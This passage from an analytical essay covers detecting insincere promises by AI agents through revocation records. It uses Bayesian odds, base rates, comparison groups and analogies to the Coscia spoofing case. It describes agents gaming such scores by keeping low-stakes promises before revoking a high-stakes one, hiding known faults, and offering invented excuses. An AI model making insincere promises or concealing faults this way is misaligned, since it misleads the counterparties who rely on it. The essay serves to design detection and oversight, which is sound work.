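(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 116

Before anyone looks at the record, the odds that S is insincere are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 116 gives odds of about 116 to 99, or a probability of 54%.

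Out of 10,000 agents, 100 would be insincere and 9,900 honest. About 11 of the insincere agents would revoke exactly four promises in ten, and so would about 10 of the honest ones. A reader who accused every agent with this record would be wrong almost half the time, even though an insincere agent is over a hundred times more likely than an honest one to have it.

Each revocation multiplies the odds by 12 and each kept promise multiplies them by about 0.42, so one entry can change the result completely:

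| Revocations in ten promises | Probability that the agent is insincere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 97% |

The probability that an agent is insincere also depends on the share of insincere agents. After four revocations, it is only 10% if one agent in a thousand is insincere, but 86% if one in twenty is.

The calculation also assumes that the promises are independent, which is often false. Suppose S's machine broke down on Thursday and S revoked four weekend bookings that afternoon. The four entries have one cause, and if readers count them as one revocation in seven opportunities, the probability that S is insincere falls from 54% to less than 0.1%.

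Honest agents also differ from one another. Suppose nine in ten honest agents revoke 2% of their promises, and the rest work in a less predictable trade and revoke 32%. The average is still 5%, but four revocations in ten are normal for some honest agents. The likelihood ratio drops to about 5, and the probability that S is insincere drops to about 5%. The simple calculation goes wrong because S's early revocations are evidence that it belongs to the less predictable trade, which makes further revocations more likely even if S is honest.

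An agent's rate can also change. Claude's sudden change in the bill-splitting game would make its first round a poor guide to the second. An insincere agent could keep nine low-stakes promises to improve its score and then revoke the high-stakes one. Readers should therefore look at the stakes of the promises as well as their number.

### Would such scores punish honesty?

Any score based on revocations gives honest agents a reason to conceal problems instead of revoking. Suppose S is honest and has revoked three of its last nine promises, and it then discovers a fault in the machine. If it revokes the tenth promise, readers who use the simple calculation will put the probability of insincerity at 54%. If it says nothing and hands over the faulty machine, and A doesn't complain, they will put it at 4%.

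The spoofing law raised the same worry. Kim and colleagues quote a former enforcement director of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, who warned that the law's vagueness would discourage legitimate trading. CME, the largest operator of futures exchanges, asked the regulator to limit the offence to orders that a trader places to mislead others and then exploits. A score for promises could likewise count only revocations that come after the creditor has relied on the promise and that leave S better off at the creditor's expense.

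If A logs that the machine was faulty and that S knew but said nothing, that entry should also hurt S's record more than an open revocation would have. This only works if A can detect the fault.

If S writes that the machine failed and the manufacturer's service record confirms it, readers can discount the revocation as evidence against S. An unsupported reason deserves little weight, since a language model can produce a plausible one for any occasion. It can still count against S, for instance if S blames a fault that will take a week to repair and rents the machine out the next day.

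Notice matters because an insincere promise usually benefits the agent making it only if it influences somebody. If S revokes while A can still accept T's offer on the same terms, S gains little and A loses little, so the score can ignore the revocation. This protects agents that report problems as soon as they find them. The test for adequate notice has to be whether the other side had already acted. A test based on a fixed number of minutes wouldn't have caught Coscia, because traders' programs reacted to his orders within milliseconds.

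Compensation can remove the profit from insincerity without proof of intent. If S pays A's full loss whenever it withdraws, readers have less need to know what S was planning. But others may lose too. In the opening example, T may have rented out its machine for less than A would have paid. Coscia's victims were even harder to find, because he traded anonymously with many others. The court accepted his $1.4 million gain as an estimate of their losses when it reviewed his sentence. A log's rules could likewise require S to give up what it gained if readers can't identify everybody it misled.

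The last safeguard is to compare S with agents that do similar work. If honest agents that rent out old machines revoke 20% of their promises, four revocations in ten give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and the probability that S is insincere barely rises above the original 1%. The choice of comparison group can decide the result, as it could in Coscia's case. His lawyers compared his orders with all other orders, more than half of which lasted less than a second. The prosecution compared his large orders with other high-frequency traders' large orders, 65% of which lasted more than a second. Neither S nor its accuser should choose the group after somebody has questioned S's record. The log could fix the groups in advance by resource type and promise length, which are already in each entry.
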